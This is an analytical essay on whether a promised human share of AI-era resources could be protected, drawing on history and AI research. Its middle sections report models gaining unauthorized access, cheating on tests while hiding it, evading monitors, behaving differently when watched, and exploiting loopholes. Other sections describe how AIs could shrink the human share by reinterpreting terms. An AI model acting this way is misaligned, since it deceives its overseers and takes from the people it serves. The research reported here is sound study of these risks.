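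Wolitzky's most pessimistic result is that if the parties can never end a fight once it starts, the probability that one has broken out approaches 1 over time. This holds in every equilibrium, whether or not both sides see the readings. If the risk of a fight ever became negligible, the claimant would start taking as much as possible. A settlement meant to last for thousands of years should therefore rely on responses that the guarantor can reverse, such as fines or a temporary halt to trade.

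### When no one knows which AI did it

Suppose a hundred AIs owe equal parts of the tribute, and the total is 0.2 percent short. The guarantor can't tell from the total alone whether every AI withheld 0.2 percent of what it owed or one AI withheld 20 percent.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who has only noisy evidence about which of several attackers struck and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too. Wolitzky told MIT News that North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity if his first instinct after every cyberattack were to retaliate against Russia and China. Similarly, among AIs that owe tribute, one that is notorious for underpaying could draw suspicion away from others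 that underpay.

If the hundred AIs were jointly liable for any shortfall and split it equally, an AI that withheld 100 would pay back only 1. If each had to pay the full shortfall, withholding would gain nothing, but 99 innocent AIs might have to pay as well. All hundred would then have a reason to agree that nothing was missing.

Recording each AI's payment separately is simpler and would show how much each had paid, but not which had understated their income. It also wouldn't help with damage that accumulates from many sources, such as dust from a hundred AIs' construction sites that dims the light reaching Earth.

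### Whether humans could check for themselves

People could check some things without matching an AI's abilities. They could measure sunlight with a simple sensor and see whether a payment had arrived. They could also check large accounts by sampling. If 0.2 percent of the entries in an AI's ledger are false, checking 1,500 entries at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, even if the ledger has billions of entries. But people would need an independent way to tell that an entry was false, and sampling the ledger would not find income that the AI never recorded.

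In 2026, people still controlled the AIs they were monitoring but missed some of what those AIs did. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had overlooked some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was found only in August. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found nothing else as serious. This was probably easier than auditing an unwilling AI, because Anthropic held the records and wanted to find the incidents.

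In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases, in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact. This is reassuring about those cases but doesn't show how many others there were.

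Asking the AIs doesn't seem to help much. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Developers commonly have one AI monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had anticipated.

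Newer models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. In simulated tests where researchers told models to get past a restriction, recent models also did so undetected by a monitor more often than earlier ones. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful.

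These results don't establish the rate at which AIs would skim from a human share. Some of the AISI tests measured what models can do when told to, and the institute gave no figures for how often models control what they write in ordinary use. None of the tests involved a payment or territory that someone had to measure over decades. Future AIs might also make themselves easier to inspect so that others will trade with them. But the results count against assuming that oversight will improve automatically as AIs become more capable.

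### What AI auditors would cost

Humans would need AIs to audit other AIs for anything they can't check themselves, and the expense alone could be a problem. If tribute is one millionth of AI income and a proper audit of that income costs one hundred-thousandth of it, the audit costs ten times as much as the tribute it protects. Humans could probably afford such audits only if AIs were already auditing one another for their own reasons, such as trade or shared taxes.

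If the auditor also owes tribute, it benefits from a lenient standard. Paying it for every shortfall it finds would give it a reason to invent some. Hiring several auditors helps if they make different mistakes. If each overlooks a given shortfall 10 percent of the time, three independent auditors all overlook it 0.1 percent of the time, but three copies of the same AI may all overlook it 10 percent of the time. Humans would have trouble telling how independent their auditors were.

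People could test an auditor by secretly creating a small shortfall and seeing whether it reported the loss. This works only if the auditor can't tell the test from an ordinary year. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI found models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. A much more capable auditor would presumably be harder to fool.

Even an honest auditor would have considerable power over the share, because it would have to decide what counts as income and which shadows on Earth count as shading. Humans might be unable to follow its reasons. It could report every number correctly and still approve a smaller payment each year.

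## Changing what the agreement means

Reinterpretation changes what the parties take the agreement to mean while its wording stays the same, as when an auditor adopts a narrower definition of income. An AI can do this openly, by publishing its reading and winning the argument for it.

### Five words with narrower meanings

Suppose the sample settlement also forbids AIs from interfering in human affairs. A competent lawyer could then narrow the meaning of at least five important words in it.

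The word *human* might be read to exclude people with edited genes or computer implants in their brains, on the grounds that the agreement was made with a species that had neither. Biological humans could lose just as much under a wider reading. If software copies of human brains count as human, an AI could run billions of them cheaply and send them most of the tribute.

An AI could interpret *Earth* as only the surface, where people live. It could then mine everything below the crust, which is more than 99 percent of the planet's mass, and claim to have left humans everything they had ever used. It could also interpret *sunlight* as only visible light and filter out the infrared, which people can't see and plants don't use for photosynthesis. Days would look as bright as before, but the planet would freeze because infrared carries roughly half of the Sun's energy.

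*Income* might mean whatever remains after costs. An AI that counts its own expansion as a cost could grow for centuries without having any.

*Interference* is probably the vaguest of the five. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played an elevator controller bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. After hearing about a deadly virus and a citywide lockdown, GPT-4 shut a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. It later let them out, reasoning that further confinement might do more harm than good. An AI that reasoned as GPT-4 first did could imprison people on the grounds that it was protecting them.

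Less extreme readings can also erode the share. If each reading removes 10 percent of what remains, five readings leave 59 percent of the share (0.9⁵) and 22 leave less than 10 percent. This calculation simplifies by treating the share as one quantity, although losing infrared light and losing tribute are different harms.

Some of these readings would also answer real questions that somebody has to decide, such as whether a person with a brain implant is human. But the AIs that owe tribute would be deciding what they owe, so we should expect most of the errors to reduce the human share. If the decisions were as likely to enlarge the share as to reduce it, they would roughly cancel out, since a 10 percent gain and a 10 percent loss leave 99 percent.

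### How one reading leads to the next

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Volokh (2003) asks when accepting a decision A makes other people more likely to adopt a decision B later. His main example is gun registration leading to confiscation. He argues that "slippery slope" is a metaphor for several different processes, and that anyone who fears B should work out which of them could operate.

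Some of the ways one decision leads to another have nothing to do with human weakness. Gun registration makes confiscation easier because the government then knows which houses to search. Similarly, AIs might set up a register of who owns what on Earth to send tribute to the right people, and a tax authority could later use it to identify whom to charge. A decision can also change who is able to oppose the next one. If registration discourages people from buying guns, fewer voters will oppose confiscation. If AIs rule that people with implants aren't human, fewer people will have standing to dispute the next ruling.

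Equal treatment can have the same effect. Once one AI has permission to cast a small shadow on Earth, a second can demand the same. Compromises may also be too hard to administer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* notes that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity was hard to apply. A rule allowing "minor" shading would require a ruling on every shadow, and AIs might drop the limit to avoid the work.

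Other mechanisms depend more on psychology. People tend to assume that an existing rule is probably justified, so a first restriction makes the next seem more reasonable. They also ignore small changes because they are busy or don't want to look like extremists. An AI with plenty of time could examine each justification afresh, but it might still ignore small changes, as a guarantor with little at stake would. Political momentum depends only partly on psychology. An early victory may impress people more than it should, but it is also evidence about who is likely to win next time.

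Volokh notes that slippery slopes would be unlikely among fully rational voters with unlimited time and single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter has a favorite position and likes others less the further they are from it. AIs might come close to being fully rational and having unlimited time, but still not have single-peaked preferences. Suppose they vote on whether to keep a ban on shading Earth. Forty percent prefer no shading, but would rather have unlimited shading than a limit that needs constant inspection. Thirty percent like limited shading best and unlimited shading least. The other thirty percent want as much shading as possible. A 60 percent majority replaces the ban with a limit, and a 70 percent majority then abolishes the limit, even though 70 percent prefer the ban to unlimited shading. They could vote to restore the ban, but by then the collectors might be in place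 and Earth's ecosystems dead. No AI has made a mistake in reasoning, unless it failed to foresee the second vote.

### Charges that humans cannot pay

AIs could also tax property while leaving every title deed valid. They might follow the nineteenth-century economist Henry George, who wanted to tax the value of land. A city flat has room for several hundred server racks, so a tax based on what the site could earn would be far more than most human occupants could pay. A tax on matter would go further, because people would owe tax even on the carbon in their bodies, which earns nothing for an AI economy. AIs would be taxed at the same rates but could afford to pay.

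One reply is that humans could benefit from growth without producing anything, by owning shares in the AI economy and paying the tax out of the returns. Whether this works depends on how fast the tax grows compared with the fund's return. Suppose someone has a fund worth 100 and owes 1 in tax in the first year. If the fund returns 10 percent a year and the tax rises by 5 percent, the fund lasts forever. If both figures are 10 percent, the tax uses up the fund in 110 years. If the fund returns 5 percent and the tax rises by 10 percent, the money runs out in the 39th year. For the fund to last indefinitely, its return must exceed the tax's growth rate by at least one percentage point, because the first year's tax is 1 percent of the fund. This is hard to achieve with a tax on land, because the supply of land is fixed and rents tend to rise with the economy around it.

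People who expect AIs to impose such taxes compare humans to the retired. Younger people could profit from a law to kill pensioners and divide their savings. They don't pass one because they hope to retire themselves, because they care about their parents, and because organizing it would be difficult. Only the last reason would apply to AIs that are indifferent to humans, and very capable AIs might soon overcome the difficulty. Optimists answer with a version of the precedent argument, that AIs that used this trick on humans might later suffer it themselves. They add that modern societies leave the Amish alone.

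Taxation is a hard case for the precedent argument because a general tax on land or matter, unlike a seizure, leaves AI titles as secure as before. Such a tax threatens only owners who earn little from what they own. The settlement could exempt the human share from all taxes, but AIs could then charge for a service instead, such as protection from asteroids.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has kept a dividend formula in its law while paying much less than the formula requires. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but would need another amendment to spend it. Since 1982 Alaska has paid residents a dividend from the fund's income, beginning with $1,000 each.

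The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the statutory formula for the dividend. The corporation that manages the fund adds up its net income over the last five fiscal years and takes 21 percent of the sum. It transfers half of that amount to a dividend fund, and the state divides the money among eligible residents. The dividends therefore total a little over half of an average year's net income.

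In 2016 the legislature approved the amount given by the formula, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker used a line-item veto to cut it to $695.65 million. Legislators met in July but did not vote on an override, which required a three-quarters majority. Each eligible resident received $1,022, about half what they had expected.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment puts the fund's income into the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". The plaintiffs argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the dividend money should move automatically, without an annual appropriation that a governor could veto.

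The court disagreed. Alaska's constitution forbids reserving state revenue for a special purpose, except "as provided in" the section that created the fund. The judges read "provided" as "supplied" rather than "permitted". The section supplies one exception, for mineral revenue going into the fund, and they held that it does not let the legislature create others for income coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

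The ruling may well be correct. The legislature had voted on the transfer every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this problem, and the judges found little sign that anyone in 1976 had intended an automatic payment. But decades of practice did not protect the recipients. The same court had described the transfer as automatic in 1994. In 2017 it said that nobody had asked it to decide that question in the earlier case, and that it was irrelevant how earlier legislatures had treated the dividend.

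Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends. Alaska was in a fiscal crisis, so the argument was serious, but a payer can make it in any bad year. Legislators have since chosen the amount annually. The dividend was $1,100 in 2017 and $3,284 in 2022, which included a one-off energy payment. In 2025 it was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled.

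The principal, which the state constitution protects, is still there. The dividend depended on an ordinary statute and shrank as soon as the state was short of money. Alaskans could vote, sue and appeal to independent judges, and they still lost half of one year's payment. People living under the sample settlement would have fewer ways to fight a cut.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, once made a promise closer to the sample settlement. When it created a for-profit company in March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that returns to investors and employees would be capped, and that its nonprofit parent would own everything above the cap. First-round investors could make up to 100 times their money, and OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds. If it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and employees. It also reserved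 some freedom, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes" while remaining committed to the mission.

OpenAI changed its profit cap before abolishing it. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, records that the company negotiated later caps investor by investor. In 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap was in "single digits", apparently for new investments. In 2023 *The Economist* and *The Information* reported that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. If those increases compounded, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty, and OpenAI could still have called itself a capped-profit company.

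In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove the cap. In a letter to employees, published by OpenAI (2025), Altman argued that the cap had suited a world in which one company might dominate the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not a world with many strong competitors. He called the new plan "not a sale, but a change of structure". He also gave the financial reason that supplying everyone with AI might eventually take trillions of dollars. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's unusual governance. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* points out that Bloomberg had reported one of the funding rounds as oversubscribed.

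The restructuring took effect in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit kept control and received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. It will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, defended the result in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), writing that the nonprofit now had a route to major resources before AGI arrives and was one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever.

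Whether the nonprofit gains from this exchange depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the caps had limited all investors and employees together to $1 trillion. The nonprofit would then have received only the payouts above $1 trillion. With 26 percent of the shares, it instead receives 26 cents of every dollar from the start, which gives it more than the caps would have until total payouts reach about $1.35 trillion. At $10 trillion, the caps would have given it $9 trillion, while the shares give it $2.6 trillion plus whatever the additional shares are worth. The nonprofit therefore loses most if OpenAI is extremely successful, which is the outcome OpenAI designed the cap for.

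Some critics worried more about control than money. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted in Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), said the May plan preserved an arrangement that had already failed to uphold the nonprofit's mission.

OpenAI dropped the cap openly, so this was more an amendment than a reinterpretation. But OpenAI kept the wording of its mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it took this to require that the nonprofit own nearly all of any enormous profit. By 2025 it thought that a quarter of the shares and wide access to its products would be enough. The attorneys general could bargain on the public's behalf, but humanity, the mission's intended beneficiary, had no vote.

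### Whether language models choose convenient readings

Language models can also exploit ambiguous wording, at least when researchers give them a goal that conflicts with the user's request. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible while complying with the user's request. The user then asked for "some". Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. In a separate test, it always interpreted the request as meaning more than one.

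A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on where the reader puts the brackets. Choi and colleagues swapped the rewards in half the cases, so that a model which always used the same reading would gain nothing on average. Several larger models did gain, by switching between readings. In one card game, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked out that it had earned 10 points, then looked for a reading worth 90 and claimed 90 points instead. Even the best models missed many opportunities, and the reasoning models in the study mostly did not exploit the loopholes. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones.

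Penalties can change how a model treats a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation on environmentally certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across models. When the regulation used the word "requires" and the prompt mentioned no fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added a $2,400 fine and said that getting caught was unlikely, compliance fell to 34 percent. A large and likely fine brought it back to 100 percent. The small fine seems to have worked as a price for breaking the rule. A modest penalty for shading Earth could likewise become a fee for permission to shade it.

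The model rarely hid these violations. In 96 percent of 6,743 cases, it mentioned the regulation but still recommended an uncertified supplier. This openness would help an overseer who could object.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification, but also that the task would count as accepted when all the tests passed. In 240 attempts, two Claude models never cheated by making their programs satisfy the wrong test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86 percent of its attempts and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. Across the five models that cheated, the reasoning showed awareness of the conflict in 97 percent of cases, but only 30 percent of the reports explained it clearly. Some reports called the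 special treatment of the wrong test a "compatibility value" or a "calibration expectation".

Ozer and Nti then added one sentence telling the models to give the specification priority, leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. Much of the earlier cheating had apparently depended on instructions that didn't rule it out.

Training can also bias a model toward convenient readings of its rules. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that models trained toward goals that conflicted with rules they were later given produced plausible justifications for breaking those rules.

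None of these experiments involved an AI trying to reduce what it owed to humans. In the first, the researchers supplied the selfish goal, and in the programming tasks the instructions really conflicted. Still, the models could find a convenient reading while knowing what the other party meant, and reinterpretation requires that ability. The large differences between models suggest that whether they use this ability depends a good deal on how developers train them.

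### Clearer terms and what they cost

Defining terms in physical units would rule out many of the narrower readings. Instead of "sunlight", the settlement could promise a fixed number of watts at the top of the atmosphere, with the present mix of wavelengths. The drawback of any firm commitment is that humans might later want something else, such as a sunshade that blocked 1 percent of the light to offset global warming. Physical units are also less useful for defining "human" and "interference".

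He et al. describe the same trade-off in law, where precise rules adapt badly and broad standards invite misuse unless institutions control how people interpret them. Using 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, they tested rewriting ambiguous rules and giving the models instructions for interpreting them. Both remedies made a panel of AI interpreters agree more often. Agreement is useful against an AI that invents its own reading, but it wouldn't help humans if the whole panel agreed on a narrow reading.

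The settlement could instead name an interpreter. Alaska had one with a good claim to independence, and the recipients still lost. An AI interpreter could have the same conflict of interest as an AI auditor, and a human one might not understand the arguments.

Resolving ambiguities in favor of humans seems more promising, and US courts already apply a similar rule to treaties with Native American nations. Even a reading that doubled the sunlight reserved for humans would take very little from the AIs, while one that mistakenly reserved too little could kill everyone on Earth. But the rule applies only if somebody first finds the agreement ambiguous. Alaska's judges thought the plain language settled the case, and an AI could claim the same for any reading it preferred.

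Volokh's discussion of constitutional rights suggests combining a fixed minimum with flexible terms. People can accept small restrictions more easily when a firm limit prevents the large ones they fear. The settlement could allow reinterpretations, sales and even sunshades, as long as together they never reduced the sunlight reaching Earth by more than, say, 2 percent from its level on the day of signing. Whoever interprets the settlement would then have to count every earlier concession before allowing another.

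## What happened to earlier shares held by groups without power

Governments have often promised land or income to people who could not defend it by force. None of these promises closely matches the sample settlement, but they show how governments have behaved when keeping a promise became inconvenient.

### The Cherokee and the settlers

In the Treaty of Hopewell (1785), the United States drew a boundary around Cherokee country, which then included parts of Georgia and Tennessee. Any American who settled beyond the line and refused to leave would lose his government's protection, and the Cherokee could punish him as they pleased. But some settlers had already built farms on the Cherokee side, and the treaty left their case to Congress. In 1791 the Cherokee gave up that land for a yearly payment, and the United States guaranteed them the rest. More settlers crossed the new line. In 1798 the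 government bought some of the land they had occupied and promised to continue its guarantee of the remainder "for ever".

This looks like salami tactics, but nobody needed to plan it, because each family wanted just one farm. The government sometimes sent soldiers to evict squatters, but it found buying the land afterwards easier and more popular than defending it. Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* describes how people at the edges of empires have gained territory for governments at home. Leaders are more likely to accept these gains when they see little geopolitical risk in doing so, and the Cherokee could not make taking their land risky enough for the government. A guarantor AI might likewise take nothing from humans itself but legalize whatever smaller AIs had already taken.

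The United States had also promised the same land to Georgia. In 1802 Georgia gave up its claims further west, and in return the federal government agreed to buy all Indian land within the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. By the late 1820s Georgia was no longer willing to wait. It extended its own laws over Cherokee territory, and prospectors poured in after gold was discovered. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force there, but Georgia kept distributing Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery, and President Andrew Jackson did not stop it.

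Even the last step took the form of an agreement. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their government, signed away all the nation's land in the East for $5 million. Most of the nation objected, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote, and in 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 people west. Perhaps 4,000 died. The whole process had taken 53 years, and by the end everyone could see what was happening. But the government could cite the newest treaty, so it never had to admit to breaking an earlier one.

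### Jefferson's policy and Jackson's

Guive Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee was a mistake even by selfish American standards. Under Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy of semi-coerced land sales, the Cherokee had taken up modern farming and set up a government that resembled the American one. Assadi blames Andrew Jackson's change of policy on racist ideology and a lack of police to keep white settlers out. He argues that the removal made tribes further west less willing to take American offers seriously, which made the Indian Wars worse.

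On AXRP, Daniel Filan drew the less comforting lesson that a system of property rights is hard to repair once someone has broken it. Each AI might have only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, but the first to do so would weaken everyone else's reasons for restraint. If a hundred such AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would seize property would be 39 percent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another. Filan pointed out that the United States would have had trouble policing Jackson because he was its president.

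Filan also noted that Jefferson's plan still took much of the Indians' land. Assadi agreed, and said the plan was economically rational, which didn't make it just.

Jefferson's methods were less gentle than the plows and training suggest. In 1803 he wrote to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, that the government would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at its trading posts. When their debts grew beyond what they could pay, he wrote, they became "willing to lop them off by a cession of lands". He expected the tribes eventually to become American citizens or move beyond the Mississippi. His administration also made the promise to Georgia. So Jefferson and Jackson disagreed more about speed and method than about where the policy should end.

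It is also unclear how much breaking its promises harmed the United States. It kept signing treaties with western tribes for another three decades, because those tribes had nobody better to deal with. The wars were expensive, but we can't tell how many of them better treatment of the Cherokee would have prevented. If Assadi is right that a rational power would have followed Jefferson, we have reason to doubt that AIs would exterminate humans, but also reason to expect them to take most of what humans own.

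### A treaty that required consent

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) concerned a promise with a much stronger safeguard. In 1867 the Treaty of Medicine Lodge set aside a reservation in what is now Oklahoma for the Kiowa and Comanche, and the Apache joined them under a separate treaty. At least three-quarters of the adult men had to sign any later treaty that gave up land the tribes held in common.

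In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures on an agreement to divide part of the reservation into individual plots and sell the rest. The government's agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, so 81 percent had apparently signed. A payment roll from a few months later listed 639 men aged 21 or over, which would put the share at only 71 percent. Counting from age 18, it listed 725 men, which would put the share at 63 percent. The agreement would also have given land to several named "friends of the Indians", including the agent who had certified the count.

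The price was $2 million for an estimated 2.15 million acres, or about 93 cents an acre. The tribes later said interpreters had told them it was $2.50 an acre. In 1899 they held a council, attended by 571 men according to its own record, and asked Congress not to go ahead. The Senate already knew about the missing signatures. Congress approved the sale anyway in 1900, with changes it never put to the tribes. The approval was a section of a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho.

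Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued in June 1901. The government replied that all but twelve members of the tribes had accepted their plots, though they had little choice, since they were about to lose the rest of the reservation. The lower courts refused to stop the sale, and the president opened the land to settlers that August, while the appeal was pending. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, settlers had been there for 17 months.

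The U.S. Supreme Court saw no need to decide whether there had been fraud or too few signatures, because it held that Congress could override a treaty with Indians whatever the treaty required. Earlier decisions had called the Indian right to land sacred, but the Court said those cases concerned states and private individuals, not Congress. It presumed that Congress had acted in perfect good faith, described the sale as "a mere change in the form of investment", and told the tribes to take any complaint to Congress.

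So the guarantee bound everyone except the government that had made it. The court even used the tribes' dependence on the government against them, reasoning that because they were its wards, Congress needed to be free to dispose of their land in an emergency without their agreement. A dominant AI could argue much the same about humans. A consent requirement protects little if the party seeking consent also counts the signatures and decides whether they matter.

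Congress did leave the tribes 480,000 acres of common pasture. It opened that to buyers as well in 1906.

### How allotment spread

Congress had already applied the same approach to much of the country. The General Allotment Act of 1887 let the president divide reservations into individual plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres. The government would hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. The government could also buy the remaining land as "surplus". Supporters thought private property would turn Indians into farmers like their white neighbors, and many also thought Indians had too much land.

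According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, Indian landholdings fell 65 percent, from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, an average loss of about 2.2 percent of the remaining land each year. About 60 million acres were lost as surplus, which often included the most productive land. Another 27 million were lost through later laws that loosened the trust. The National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus* gives a total loss of more than 86 million acres, close to the sum of those two figures.

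Congress loosened the trust in small steps. In 1891 it let owners lease their plots if they could not work them because of age or disability. In 1900 it added "inability" as a reason, which could cover almost anyone. From 1902 heirs could sell plots they had inherited, and one heir whom officials considered competent could demand the sale of the whole plot. In 1906 Congress let the secretary of the interior declare an owner competent, with or without the owner's knowledge. This declaration ended the trust and made the land taxable. Some people then lost their land at auction over taxes they didn't know they owed.

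Owners whom officials considered competent could already sell their plots. A 1907 law let those considered incompetent sell too, and a 1908 law let the secretary sell a dead owner's plot if the heirs were incompetent.

None of these laws repealed the promise to hold the land for its owners' benefit, and most of them sound reasonable. A disabled owner might want to lease out a field, and a family might prefer money to a plot with a dozen owners. Many owners sold because the government had given them poor land and no equipment, and they had nothing else to sell. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 27 million acres was lost to encroachment and how much to voluntary sale, though surely many of the sales were not voluntary in any useful sense.

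Exemptions did not last either. The 1887 act left out the Cherokee and several other tribes in what became Oklahoma. The government had also promised the Cherokee that no state would ever include their land without their consent. Congress extended allotment to these tribes in the 1890s, and their land became part of the new state of Oklahoma in 1907.

After a critical official report in 1928, Congress ended allotment in 1934 and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely, but it did not give back most of what the tribes had lost. Courts have since revived some old promises. In 1980 the Supreme Court declined to presume that Congress had acted in good faith when it took the Black Hills from the Sioux, and upheld an award of money. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. In 2020 the Court ruled that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation in Oklahoma, so the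 reservation still existed for purposes of criminal law, although outsiders had owned most of the land for generations. Written terms can be worth having even after a guarantor has ignored them for a century, if someone with power later wants to enforce them.

### India's privy purses

On AXRP, Assadi observes that British rule in India left some local royal families with their lands and titles, and that Hyderabad's rulers lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left. He offers this as evidence that conquerors seldom take everything. The princes' holdings were less secure under the independent Indian government that succeeded the British.

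India had more than 550 princes at independence in 1947. The new government persuaded them to give up their states. In return, it promised each an annual payment called a privy purse, generally set as a fraction of the state's former revenue. Article 291 of the 1950 constitution guaranteed the payments and exempted them from income tax. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who had overseen the negotiations, told the assembly drafting the constitution that the payments were a small price for a bloodless revolution, and that failing to make them would be a breach of faith.

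Over two decades the payments lost much of their value, because the agreements fixed them in rupees and prices roughly doubled. The government also gave some heirs smaller purses than their fathers had received. By 1970 the purses made up only about a thousandth of the central government's spending, but a poor country was still paying hereditary pensions to some very rich men, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to end them.

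Gandhi's government first tried to amend the constitution. The amendment passed the lower house but failed in the upper house by a fraction of a vote, with 149 in favor and 149⅓ needed for a two-thirds majority. The government then tried reinterpreting the constitution, which defined a ruler as somebody the president recognized as one. The president withdrew recognition from every prince at once, which would have left Article 291 in force with nobody to pay. The Supreme Court struck down the order in December 1970. Gandhi called an early election and won a large majority, and in December 1971 Parliament abolished the purses by amending the constitution.

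The court rejected a reading of the constitution that suited the government, but it could not stop Parliament from changing the text. Parliament took about 16 months to end the guarantee, which had already lost more than half its value to inflation. The payments were a small share of the budget, but that did not protect the princes because the objection was to paying them at all. They kept much of their private property, and some turned their palaces into hotels. As with Alaska's dividend, the annual payment was easier to cut than the assets the recipients held themselves.

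### Protected natural areas

Wild animals have even less power than the people in these cases. They can't vote, sue or understand what a government has promised them. Their nearest equivalent to a human share is a park or reserve, and governments regularly reduce these protections. Conservation researchers divide the reductions into downgrading, which permits more human activity in a protected area; downsizing, which shrinks it; and degazettement, which abolishes it.

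Mascia and colleagues (2014) found 543 such rollbacks between 1900 and 2010 in 57 countries across Africa, Asia and Latin America. Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, recorded 3,749 rollbacks in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. These removed about 520,000 square kilometres from protection and weakened the rules on another 1.66 million. Of the 3,749 rollbacks, 62 percent were linked to industrial-scale extraction and development.

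They also found that 78 percent had happened since 2000. Part of this increase is real, but recent laws are easier to find, and there are now many more protected areas to weaken. Protected areas now cover roughly 20 million square kilometres of land, and the area governments removed from protection in 126 years equals less than 3 percent of that.

This is the most encouraging case here, though less so than it looks. Governments have tended to put parks on high, dry or remote land that few people wanted. Parks that contained something valuable often lost land or protection. In 1905 Congress removed roughly a third of Yosemite National Park, partly to benefit miners and loggers, and in 1913 it let San Francisco dam one of the park's valleys. Governments also weakened the rules over about three times as much park area as they removed, so a map of park boundaries would not show most of the change.

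Some rollbacks can be reversed. President Trump cut the Bears Ears National Monument in Utah by about 85 percent in 2017, and President Biden restored it in 2021, before anyone had done much mining there. The reservoir in Yosemite, however, is still there. In both disputes, the defenders wanted the place for themselves or cared about its wildlife, and without such defenders a park would have had only its poor soil to protect it.

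### Seizures of territory between states

States can usually fight back, but they too lose land mostly when others seize it, and seldom by giving in to threats. Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counted 112 seizures of territory by *fait accompli* between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats that led a state to hand territory over. The second count leaves out private threats, so it probably understates how often coercion works.

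Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer entire states nearly died out after 1945, but attempts to conquer parts of states remained much more common than earlier research had recognized. Many scholars had believed that conquest in general had nearly died out because states accepted a norm against it. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now a state more often seizes a small area and tries to avoid a war, and it increasingly picks places with few people and no garrison. Altman concludes that states are avoiding wars while still trying to change borders.

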